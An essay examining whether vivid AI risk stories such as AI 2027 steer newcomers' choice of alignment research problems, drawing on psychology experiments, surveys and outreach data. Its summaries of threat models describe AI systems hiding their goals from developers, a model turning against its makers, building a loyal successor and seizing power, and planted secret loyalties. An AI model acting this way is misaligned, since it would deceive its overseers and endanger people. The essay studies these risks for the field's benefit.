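# How vivid risk narratives steer newcomers' choice of alignment research problems

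## Risk stories, newcomers and the choice of research problem

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of its technical side is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Newcomers, meaning people in a first AI safety course, fellowship or project, have to choose a problem to work on. Some have just encountered a vivid risk narrative, which is a concrete account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, with actors, dates and events. Whether these narratives influence the choice of problem is an open question. If they do, newcomers may concentrate on the dangers that popular stories dramatize and leave few people working on others.

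The field is small and growing fast, so newcomers' choices have a large effect on what it studies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) fits exponential curves to counts of organizations and staff, and estimates growth at 24% a year for technical AI safety organizations and 21% a year for their full-time-equivalent staff. At 21% a year, headcount doubles in a little over three and a half years. Even if nobody ever left, about half the technical staff would have arrived within that time, so a preference they shared for certain problems would soon become the whole field's. That concentration could be what the field needs if the popular stories happen to depict the most serious danger.

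### AI 2027 as a running example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the best-known recent narrative of this kind. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research, while China steals one of its models and trails a few months behind. By September the company's newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is working against its makers. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the government's trust and directs a vast build-up of robots. In mid-2030 a merged American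 and Chinese AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and rebuild from models whose reasoning they can read. The resulting superintelligence answers to the small committee, which on the whole uses its power well.

The five authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, chose this level of detail on purpose. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. They presented *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),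 that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis is worth working through even when it is unlikely. A reader who remembers the plot but forgets these caveats could easily mistake one worked example for the forecast. The person who cross-posted *AI 2027* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, suggested sharing it "especially with people new to AGI risk".

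### The threats

A threat model is a stated account of how a particular harm from AI would come about. Four of them matter most here.

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own seize power from humans. They might hide those goals from their developers until they are strong enough to act on them. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours gives this danger its highest priority rating in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

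In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group seizes or entrenches power using AI that follows their orders. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a longer report, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Replacing those people with AI systems removes that check. The summary describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems openly loyal to them, plant secret loyalties that each generation of models then builds into the next, or keep the strongest capabilities in planning, weapons design and hacking to themselves.

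In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains the reasoning, which comes from a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because they depend on people's labour, votes and spending. AI weakens that dependence, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. A company board that overruled its AI's strategy might see the share price collapse because the AI's plan really was better. This can happen without any person or AI system lying. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats such scenarios as a new class, distinct from conventional accounts in which AI systems take control quickly.

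Misuse means deliberately using AI to do serious harm, for example to make a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists misuse as one of four areas of risk, alongside misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its remedy for misuse is largely to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile actors. A coup carried out with AI is also misuse in the everyday sense, but it makes sense to count human takeover separately because the most likely culprits in *AI-enabled coups* are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who would already have access to those capabilities.

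These categories overlap. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about extreme concentration of power, lists deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" (the idea that the powerful stop investing in people once AI does the work) as possible routes to that outcome, and expresses a wish that researchers understood their relative importance better.

*AI 2027* covers the four threats very unevenly. Misaligned takeover drives the plot and causes the catastrophe. Human takeover gets a long passage on how executives or a president might seize power, and the slowdown ending leaves a committee in control of a superintelligence, but no coup happens. Misuse appears briefly when outside testers find that one model could guide amateurs toward a bioweapon. The model proves hard to trick while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, and the plot moves on.

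The race ending of *AI 2027* shares many features with gradual disempowerment. People lose their jobs to AI, officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations, and by late 2029 humans realize they are obsolete. But the AI in the story is plotting a takeover, and gradual disempowerment can happen without a plot. A reader could finish the story with a clear picture of AI takeover, a weaker one of human power grabs, and very little sense that humans might lose control without anyone plotting to take it. If stories do steer newcomers, *AI 2027* should draw them to research on these three risks in roughly that order.

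### Research areas, and why a method is not a threat

Newcomers usually join a research area, meaning a family of methods, rather than a group devoted to one risk such as AI takeover. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Oversight research is about supervising AI systems that may not be trustworthy, including systems whose output people cannot easily check.

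Research in one area can address several threats, and evaluations are the clearest example. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, has separate entries for tests of autonomous action (13 papers), tests of a model's awareness of itself and its situation (11 papers), and tests of knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons (6 papers). Two people who both tick "evaluations" on a form may therefore be working on different threats. Someone who tests for weapons knowledge is mostly working on misuse, while someone who tests whether a model can tell it is being tested is probably worried about deception, and so about takeover.

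Monitoring is harder to sort because the same tool can do both jobs. A monitor that catches an AI pursuing a secret agenda is useful whether the AI developed the agenda itself or was given it by a company's chief executive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes monitoring in its defences against both misuse and misaligned models. *AI-enabled coups* similarly says that several of its remedies also reduce the risk of AI takeover: watching AI activity for suspicious behaviour, securing the training process against insiders, and auditing models for hidden loyalties.

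A method can also help with one threat and make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid adding to this risk, and they single out robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and good governance as ways to reduce it. But a newcomer who improves one of the common techniques to reduce takeover risk may also be adding to misuse risk.

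So if half the fellows in a cohort do interpretability, the cohort has clustered on a method, but not necessarily on a threat. To find the threat, we have to look at each project's theory of change, the explanation of how the work would reduce a stated risk. In the catalogue's entry on "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, the theory of change is that the tools should help detect hidden goals in real models. That places the work nearest to misaligned takeover, though a different researcher could use the same tools to look for secret loyalties. Some projects will name two threats, and a count must either split them or include them under both, which makes the shares add up to more than 100%.

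A researcher's method does, however, give some evidence of which risk they are working on. Most of the remedies that 80,000 Hours lists for gradual disempowerment lie outside the three areas above. These include measuring how much influence humans still have, taxing AI-generated revenue and strengthening democratic processes. A fellow who spends three months studying the internals of a language model could be working on takeover, coups or misuse, but is probably not working on gradual disempowerment.

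*AI 2027* dramatizes methods as well as threats. Interpretability probes detect Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover, and in the slowdown ending, a model that has to reason in readable English averts disaster. A reader might want to build that sort of tool without having compared the threats at all.

### The hypothesis in a testable form

Take newcomers who entered the field at about the same time, and divide them into those who came through a vivid risk narrative and those who came some other way. The hypothesis is that a larger share of the story-recruited group works on the threat the story dramatizes, and a smaller share works on threats it leaves out. The over-representation ratio puts a number on this:

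ratio for a threat = (share of story-recruited newcomers working on it) ÷ (share of other newcomers working on it)

In an invented example, 60% of story-recruited newcomers work on misaligned AI takeover, compared with 40% of other newcomers, a ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. For gradual disempowerment, the shares are 2% and 6%, a ratio of about 0.33. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, with a ratio above 1 for the threat that stories dramatize and below 1 for the one they omit. If stories made no difference, both ratios would be close to 1.

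Small groups make the ratio unreliable. With 20 people in each group, 60% against 40% means 12 people against 8. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio then runs from about 0.8 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 1.2 to 1.8.

The ratio also does not measure crowding. If 70% of both groups worked on takeover, the field would be heavily concentrated, but the ratio would be exactly 1. The ratio can also miss indirect influence. A newcomer who has never read *AI 2027* may choose a takeover project from the list of a mentor who has read it and was influenced by it. Counting that newcomer in the comparison group raises the group's takeover share and lowers the ratio toward 1.

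### Selection and influence

Even a large, precisely measured ratio would leave the main question open, because two processes can produce it. A story may attract people who were already worried about takeover (selection), or it may change what a person chooses to work on (influence).

The invented figures above are consistent with either explanation. Suppose that 80% of people who already worry about takeover go on to work on it, and 20% of everyone else do. The table shows two ways to arrive at the 60% and 40% figures.

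| Invented case | Already worried: story-recruited | Already worried: others | What the story changes | Working on takeover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | two thirds | one third | nobody's choice | 60% against 40% | 1.5 |
| Influence only | one third | one third | raises the 20% to 50% among story-recruited people who were not worried | 60% against 40% | 1.5 |

Comparing people who had the same level of worry beforehand would distinguish the two cases. Under pure selection, the ratio within each level is 1. In the influence case, it is 2.5 among people who were not worried before (50% against 20%). This comparison requires a record of what people believed before they encountered the story, and asking them years later is a poor substitute. Assigning the story at random would be a cleaner test. Psychologists do this to study judgements of risk, though a shift in judgement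 does not show that someone would choose a different research problem.

Whether a story influences newcomers or selects them affects how neglected other problems become. Influence draws people away from other problems, as when someone who would have studied gradual disempowerment studies takeover instead. Selection can add people to one problem without taking any from the rest. If a field has 100 researchers, five of them on gradual disempowerment, and a story brings in 50 more people who all work on takeover, the share on gradual disempowerment falls from 5% to 3.3%, but five people still work on it. Their work loses out only if the new arrivals take fellowship places or money that would otherwise have gone to it.

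Newcomers could also cluster on takeover for reasons other than stories. Mentors may offer projects on it, funders may pay for it, or it may suit experiments that take only a few months. Newcomers may also have weighed the arguments and decided that takeover is the most serious danger.

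## What a vivid story does to a reader's judgement of risk

If vivid stories steer newcomers, they presumably do so by making the danger they depict seem more likely or more urgent. Psychologists have studied whether stories do this since the 1970s, mostly in areas far from AI, such as elections, advertising and health warnings. Their theories give good reasons to expect an effect, but the evidence that it is large is weaker.

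### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in a 1973 paper. In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. When 99 listeners were asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, mostly recalled more of the famous ones, so the first group had apparently judged number by ease of recall.

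Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so readers would have to rely on imagination rather than memory to judge its risk. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 US presidential election to picture Jimmy Carter winning and others to picture Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had pictured. A second experiment, about good and bad seasons for a college football team, had similar results.

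If Carroll's result carries over, *AI 2027* should make takeover, but not gradual disempowerment, seem likelier to its readers. That is far from certain, because his participants already knew what winning an election looks like. Still, some people who study AI worry about this sort of imbalance. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make the dangers of AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

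### Why added detail makes a forecast feel likelier

Every detail in a forecast is another way for it to be wrong. Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A combination of two events cannot be more probable than either event by itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this perhaps the most basic qualitative law of probability and show that people regularly break it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

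Their most relevant experiment involved 115 professional forecasters at a congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland that year. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

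Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group therefore had nothing prompting it to read its statement as "suspension but no invasion".

A story with several steps multiplies the problem. Suppose that a plot has five steps, that each has an 80% chance of happening, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all five happen is

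0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

A story made up entirely of probable steps is therefore twice as likely to fail somewhere as to come true in full. It seems more likely than that to a reader because each step explains the next.

If 80% is each step's overall probability, the 33% figure assumes that the steps are independent. If they tend to occur together, the plot is more likely than 33%, up to 80% in the extreme case. But often the 80% means the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, and then the plot's probability is 33% whether or not the steps are independent.

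The 33% is the probability of one particular plot, and an AI takeover could happen in many other ways. A reader who decides that the plot of *AI 2027* is improbable has learned little about the probability of takeover, so this arithmetic is not a good reason to dismiss the danger.

The arithmetic also applies to dates. The AI Futures Project noted that 2027 had been its single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later. The two statements are consistent, though the note can look like backpedalling. A writer who picks the most likely next event at every step will leave out wars, new laws and factory failures, because each of them is unlikely. Suppose ten such events could each cause a long delay, and each has an independent 10% chance of occurring. The most likely single course of events contains none of them, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

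Events in a story built this way will tend to happen sooner than in its writer's median forecast. A newcomer who treats the story's dates as the expected ones will think there is less time than the writer does, and may rule out any research that needs more than a couple of years.

### Absorption in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed a different mechanism in 2000, which they called transportation: a reader becomes so absorbed in a story that they lose awareness of the real world. In their experiments, people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall, then filled in a questionnaire on how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that society should restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients. They also noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Telling readers that the story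 was fiction made little difference.

If the same holds for *AI 2027*, labelling it as one of many possible futures may do little to limit its effect on an absorbed reader. However, much of this evidence is correlational. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more absorbing, so selection is again hard to separate from influence.

Two recent randomized experiments make absorption look less central. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool based on the principles of narrative transportation. Some participants used it to co-write a story with an AI system about their own lives after a policy failure. In the first experiment (1,007 participants), the failure was a cut in science funding that delayed the participant's medical appointment by 14 months. In the second (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites.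 For comparison, other participants read an expert's story on the same topic or used the tool to write about something unrelated.

The personal story made the risk feel closer to the participant's own life than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Most of the indirect effect on attitudes came through this feeling of closeness, and almost none came through absorption without closeness. Ashkinaze and colleagues caution that this breakdown is only suggestive because they did not randomize closeness. If it is right, *AI 2027* may be less persuasive than it looks, since its story is about presidents and company leaders and the reader does not appear in it.

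The effect on attitudes was also much less consistent than the effect on closeness. Compared with the expert's story, the personal story raised support for protective policies by 0.16 standard deviations in the science-funding experiment and by 0.54 in the satellite experiment. The second experiment asked different attitude questions, which may explain some of that gap. In the science-funding experiment, attitudes changed almost entirely among people who knew little about the subject, which is roughly the position of newcomers to AI safety.

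### How strong the effect of vividness is

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and added that it can make them either more or less favourable.

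Almost everyone believes that vividness persuades, perhaps because vivid messages seem persuasive. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. A scenario's reputation for changing minds should therefore be treated with caution, since people in AI safety may sincerely believe that a famous scenario changed many minds and be wrong.

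Later evidence gives more support to the idea that vividness persuades. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments that randomly assigned a total of 7,575 participants to a vivid or a plain version of a message. On average, the vivid version shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An attitude shift of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would be closer to the message's position than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 59% of the time, against 50% if vividness had no effect.

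The true figure may be lower. Without the outlying studies, the averages fall to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. The published results are also lopsided in a way that can happen when journals reject small studies with null findings. Blondé and Girandola consider this unlikely because their test for it was not significant. But the test came close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), so the smaller estimates seem safer.

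Vividness also shifted attitudes less for negative topics, such as a disease, than for positive ones, such as a product for sale. AI catastrophe is a negative topic, so vivid stories about it may shift attitudes less. But personal testimony affected intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, so stories with characters may have a larger effect on what readers intend to do. In one earlier experiment, vividness affected people's judgement only after a delay. Newcomers often choose a project months after reading a story, so a test that ends ten minutes after the reading could miss the story's effect on that choice.

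### Experiments on AI risk

The largest tests with AI risk are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but participants read only five short items, which lacked the characters and plot of a vivid risk narrative.

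Arguments also change people's risk estimates a little. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal series of polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, before and after reading one argument. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. The eleven arguments included a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, which is a reason to doubt ratings of how compelling a message is.

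Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates of risk more than arguments about dangerous new agents. So the public does not seem to be generally drawn to takeover scenarios. If newcomers who read stories do favour those scenarios, the stories themselves, or the sort of person who reads them, would better explain this.

People who know little about the subject seem easiest to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by 6 percentage points. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, it rose by 12 points, and nobody lowered their estimate. Among the ten self-described experts,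 two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The survey had no comparison group, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The event was also mainly argument, including counterarguments from Kestin, so the results can't be used to measure the effect of adding a story.

Self-reports suggest a much larger effect than comparisons of people's answers before and after. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. In the AI Impacts poll, which made the before-and-after comparison, only a fifth gave a higher answer afterward. The two groups saw different material, but the gap is probably still a reason to doubt newcomers' own accounts of what changed their minds.

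### Story against argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to comparing a story about AI risk directly with an argument. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, who rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The texts were an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotionally resonant scenario of the near future; an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general; and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

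Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and responses were similar across the readings. Participants found Russell's argument the most plausible. One person complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The study was too small to settle much, however. Only 87 people got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. That is nearly three times the average effect of vividness on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola's review. If stories about AI risk have an effect of the usual size, Field would probably have missed it.

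Participants' prior knowledge predicted their views better than what they had just read. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Unfamiliarity with safety research may cause some scepticism, as Field suggests, but worried people also seek out safety research, and the sample included some professional safety researchers.

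A reader's taste may also matter. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Their favourite was a series by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change in kind as they grow, and their least favourite was Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. They commonly complained that the readings were speculative, philosophical or too focused on fears.

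Readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* objected in the comments that liking a text is different from changing one's mind. Steinhardt's series barely discusses catastrophic risk, so it gave researchers little to disagree with. None of the eight texts was a story with dates and a plot, but people who wanted evidence and disliked speculation would presumably not have liked one. If such people avoid stories, or read them and lose interest, newcomers who arrive through stories will already differ from other newcomers.

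Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the general public in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, well behind jobs and children. They think *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to most people, who have a poor intuition for exponential growth, although they did not test it. They also say that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear about mortal danger and act on it. If they are right, a scenario like *AI 2027* works partly by selecting the few people who respond to it.

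Even a near date may add less to readers' alarm than expected. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed.

### Do dramatic risks crowd out the others?

The hypothesis about newcomers also requires that attention to one threat reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this idea, that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent sign of it. In their first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance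 after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate concerns largely unsupported, because attention to those concerns has held steady or grown alongside such talk.

This is decent evidence against the simple version of the worry, but it does not transfer easily to newcomers. A survey participant can give every risk a high rating, whereas a newcomer with a three-month fellowship can usually do only one project. Newcomers can become more concerned about two threats and still choose to work on the more dramatic one. The experiments also compared existential risk with harms such as bias and misinformation, so they did not test whether a takeover story draws attention away from gradual disempowerment, which is itself a threat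 to humanity's long-term future.

### The case for writing scenarios

The best argument for concrete scenarios is that detail makes assumptions easier to check. The claim that "AI could escape human control" is hard to criticize because it is so general. *AI 2027* specifies a date for automated coding, puts a single American company in the lead, and describes a particular way for a model to acquire its own goals, and a critic can dispute any of these. A writer who has to explain how each month's events lead to the next may also discover that a step is missing.

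The forecasters' Poland question unexpectedly lends the argument some support. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland would learn something from the longer statement, which included both the invasion and a diplomatic break, and could reasonably raise their estimate of a break. Their mistake would be to rate the invasion and the break together as more likely than the break alone after seeing both statements. Similarly, a reader who learns of an overlooked route to AI takeover has a reason to think takeover more likely, but no reason to favour that route over all the rest.

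*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is mixed evidence that detail leads to better checking. El Louadi sets out to examine the reasoning behind *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* link by link, as a defender of scenarios would hope. But the links are an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, which El Louadi traces to work by I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, so a critic could have examined them without a scenario.

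El Louadi also says both works assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This leaves out the caveats and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. If an academic critic can mistake the scenario for a near-certain prediction, a newcomer can too.

A scenario doesn't necessarily make readers expect the outcome it depicts. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a randomized test in which about half of the 42 participants first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have made them think cooperation between the two countries was *more* likely, but with only about 21 people in each group, the evidence is weak at best.

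The defence of scenarios seems stronger when they are used as a research tool than as an introduction to the field. To check a scenario, a reader has to know rival accounts and have some idea of how probable each step is. Experts can do this, but a newcomer feels the vividness straight away and may not be able to check the scenario for years. Stories about other threats would help, since a newcomer who also read a good gradual disempowerment scenario would at least have two dangers to picture.

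### From concern to a research problem

All these experiments measured probabilities, concern, attitudes, intentions or whether people liked what they read, and none had participants choose a research problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises a related limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's result, which counts against a simple account of individual distraction but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas.

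The closest evidence to a forced choice comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth, although specialists who rated risks in their own areas had placed it only twentieth for severity. One explanation in the paper is that risks outside a person's expertise may be especially salient. If so, salience can shape priorities even among experts. But overreliance isn't a dramatic danger, so salience need not favour the most dramatic risks. Choosing a top concern also requires no commitment from an expert, unlike choosing a project, which takes months of work.

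Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by randomly assigning fellowship applicants to read either a takeover story or a plain argument for the same threat, then asking them to rank real projects on several threats. A third group could read a story about gradual disempowerment, which would show whether any vivid story attracts people to its own subject. With about 97 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% against 40% in the share choosing takeover projects. They would need several times as many people to detect the smaller effects typical of vividness.

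## How newcomers meet these stories before choosing a problem

A story can steer a newcomer's choice of problem only if the newcomer comes across it before choosing. Newcomers had a good chance of coming across *AI 2027* that early because it reached a much larger audience than most writing on AI safety, and its promoters put links to courses, fellowships and jobs next to it. But nobody has tracked its readers from the story to a research project. The evidence is limited to audience figures, surveys about how people got involved, and application counts, each from a different group of people.

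### The audience for AI 2027

About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Far more have seen the story as a video. 80,000 Hours released a 34-minute adaptation on 9 July 2025, the first long video on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The video team reports in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* that by late December the adaptation had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and had brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

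In 2024, people spent about 579,000 hours on everything 80,000 Hours produced, including its podcast and website. People have spent more than twice that long watching one video about *AI 2027*.

Most of those viewers left early. The average view lasted about ten minutes, or 29% of the video, so at most 29% of views covered the whole video, and probably fewer did. The AI in the story turns against its makers well after the ten-minute mark, and the invitation to take a course or look for a job comes in the last minute.

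The video team admits it lacks good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By that estimate, the video was worth anywhere from under 5,000 hours of reading to about 467,000, which is three times what the website got in all of 2024.

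The video also changes the story. Its race ending leaves out the biological weapons, and humanity dies out because it is in the AI's way. In his closing remarks, the host, Aric Floyd, calls the committee left in charge in the slowdown ending a "scary and shocking" concentration of power. Someone who came to AI safety through the video may therefore worry more about human power grabs than someone who read the original, but a survey question about "AI 2027" alone would put them in the same group.

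The channel's second long video was about a real event, in which the chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. It had 2.7 million views by the same date, less than a third as many, though viewers watched a larger part of it. The team thinks *AI 2027* did better partly because people shared it more and its climax was more emotional. With only two videos, which also differed in novelty and came out three months apart, it's hard to say how much the takeover plot contributed.

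### Where the story sends people next

*AI 2027* has its own advice page for readers, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*. The page suggests taking a course in technical alignment or AI governance and focusing on the parts about existential risk. For readers who want to do technical research, it suggests considering MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It also names the research organizations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. It lists several fellowships for policy work and has shorter suggestions on journalism, information security and donating.

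The page's reading list has roughly the same emphasis as the story. The main recommendations include the report on AI-enabled coups and an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. A longer list in a footnote adds titles such as *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* and *Scheming AIs*. None of the titles is about gradual disempowerment. So if readers of *AI 2027* end up working on takeover, the reading list may have influenced them as much as the plot. The list would be fairly easy to change, since adding a link takes much less work than writing another scenario.

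Viewers of the video get more varied advice if they follow further links. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, which introduced the video to newsletter subscribers, links to the authors' page and to 80,000 Hours' AGI careers hub. During 2025, the organization also added articles to its website on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment. Viewers could therefore find the threats that *AI 2027* plays down, but there are no public figures on how many do.

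Soon after the video came out, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to where the links led. The critic followed a prominent link to careers and then to jobs, and found that three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The critic argued that a lot of safety work inside these companies had helped them ship products, and that sending people there had weakened independent academic research.

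An 80,000 Hours employee answered a similar complaint from someone else. He said that the job board's policy was not to list jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies, that 80,000 Hours would not list a job it thought was harmful, and that he welcomed reports of mistakes. This reasonably explains which jobs belong on the board, but it does not address the complaint about which ones a new viewer sees first. The order could affect which problem a newcomer chooses, because someone who joins a company will probably work on whatever the company needs.

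### What first brought people in

Surveys suggest that most people arrive by less dramatic routes. The best data are on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, from which many people have entered AI safety. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved, more than for any other factor, according to 80,000 Hours. Respondents had most often first heard of EA from a personal contact (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%).

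Personal contact also seems to matter more for people who stay. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% said it had been important for getting involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Some of the gap could be because engaged people have had more time to make friends in the movement.

The figures for 80,000 Hours are probably too high, because 18.5% of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%.

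Stories rarely appear in the answers. Of the 111 people who named a book as their introduction, about five chose *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Others mentioned it under LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. The book teaches a style of reasoning and is not a story of AI catastrophe.

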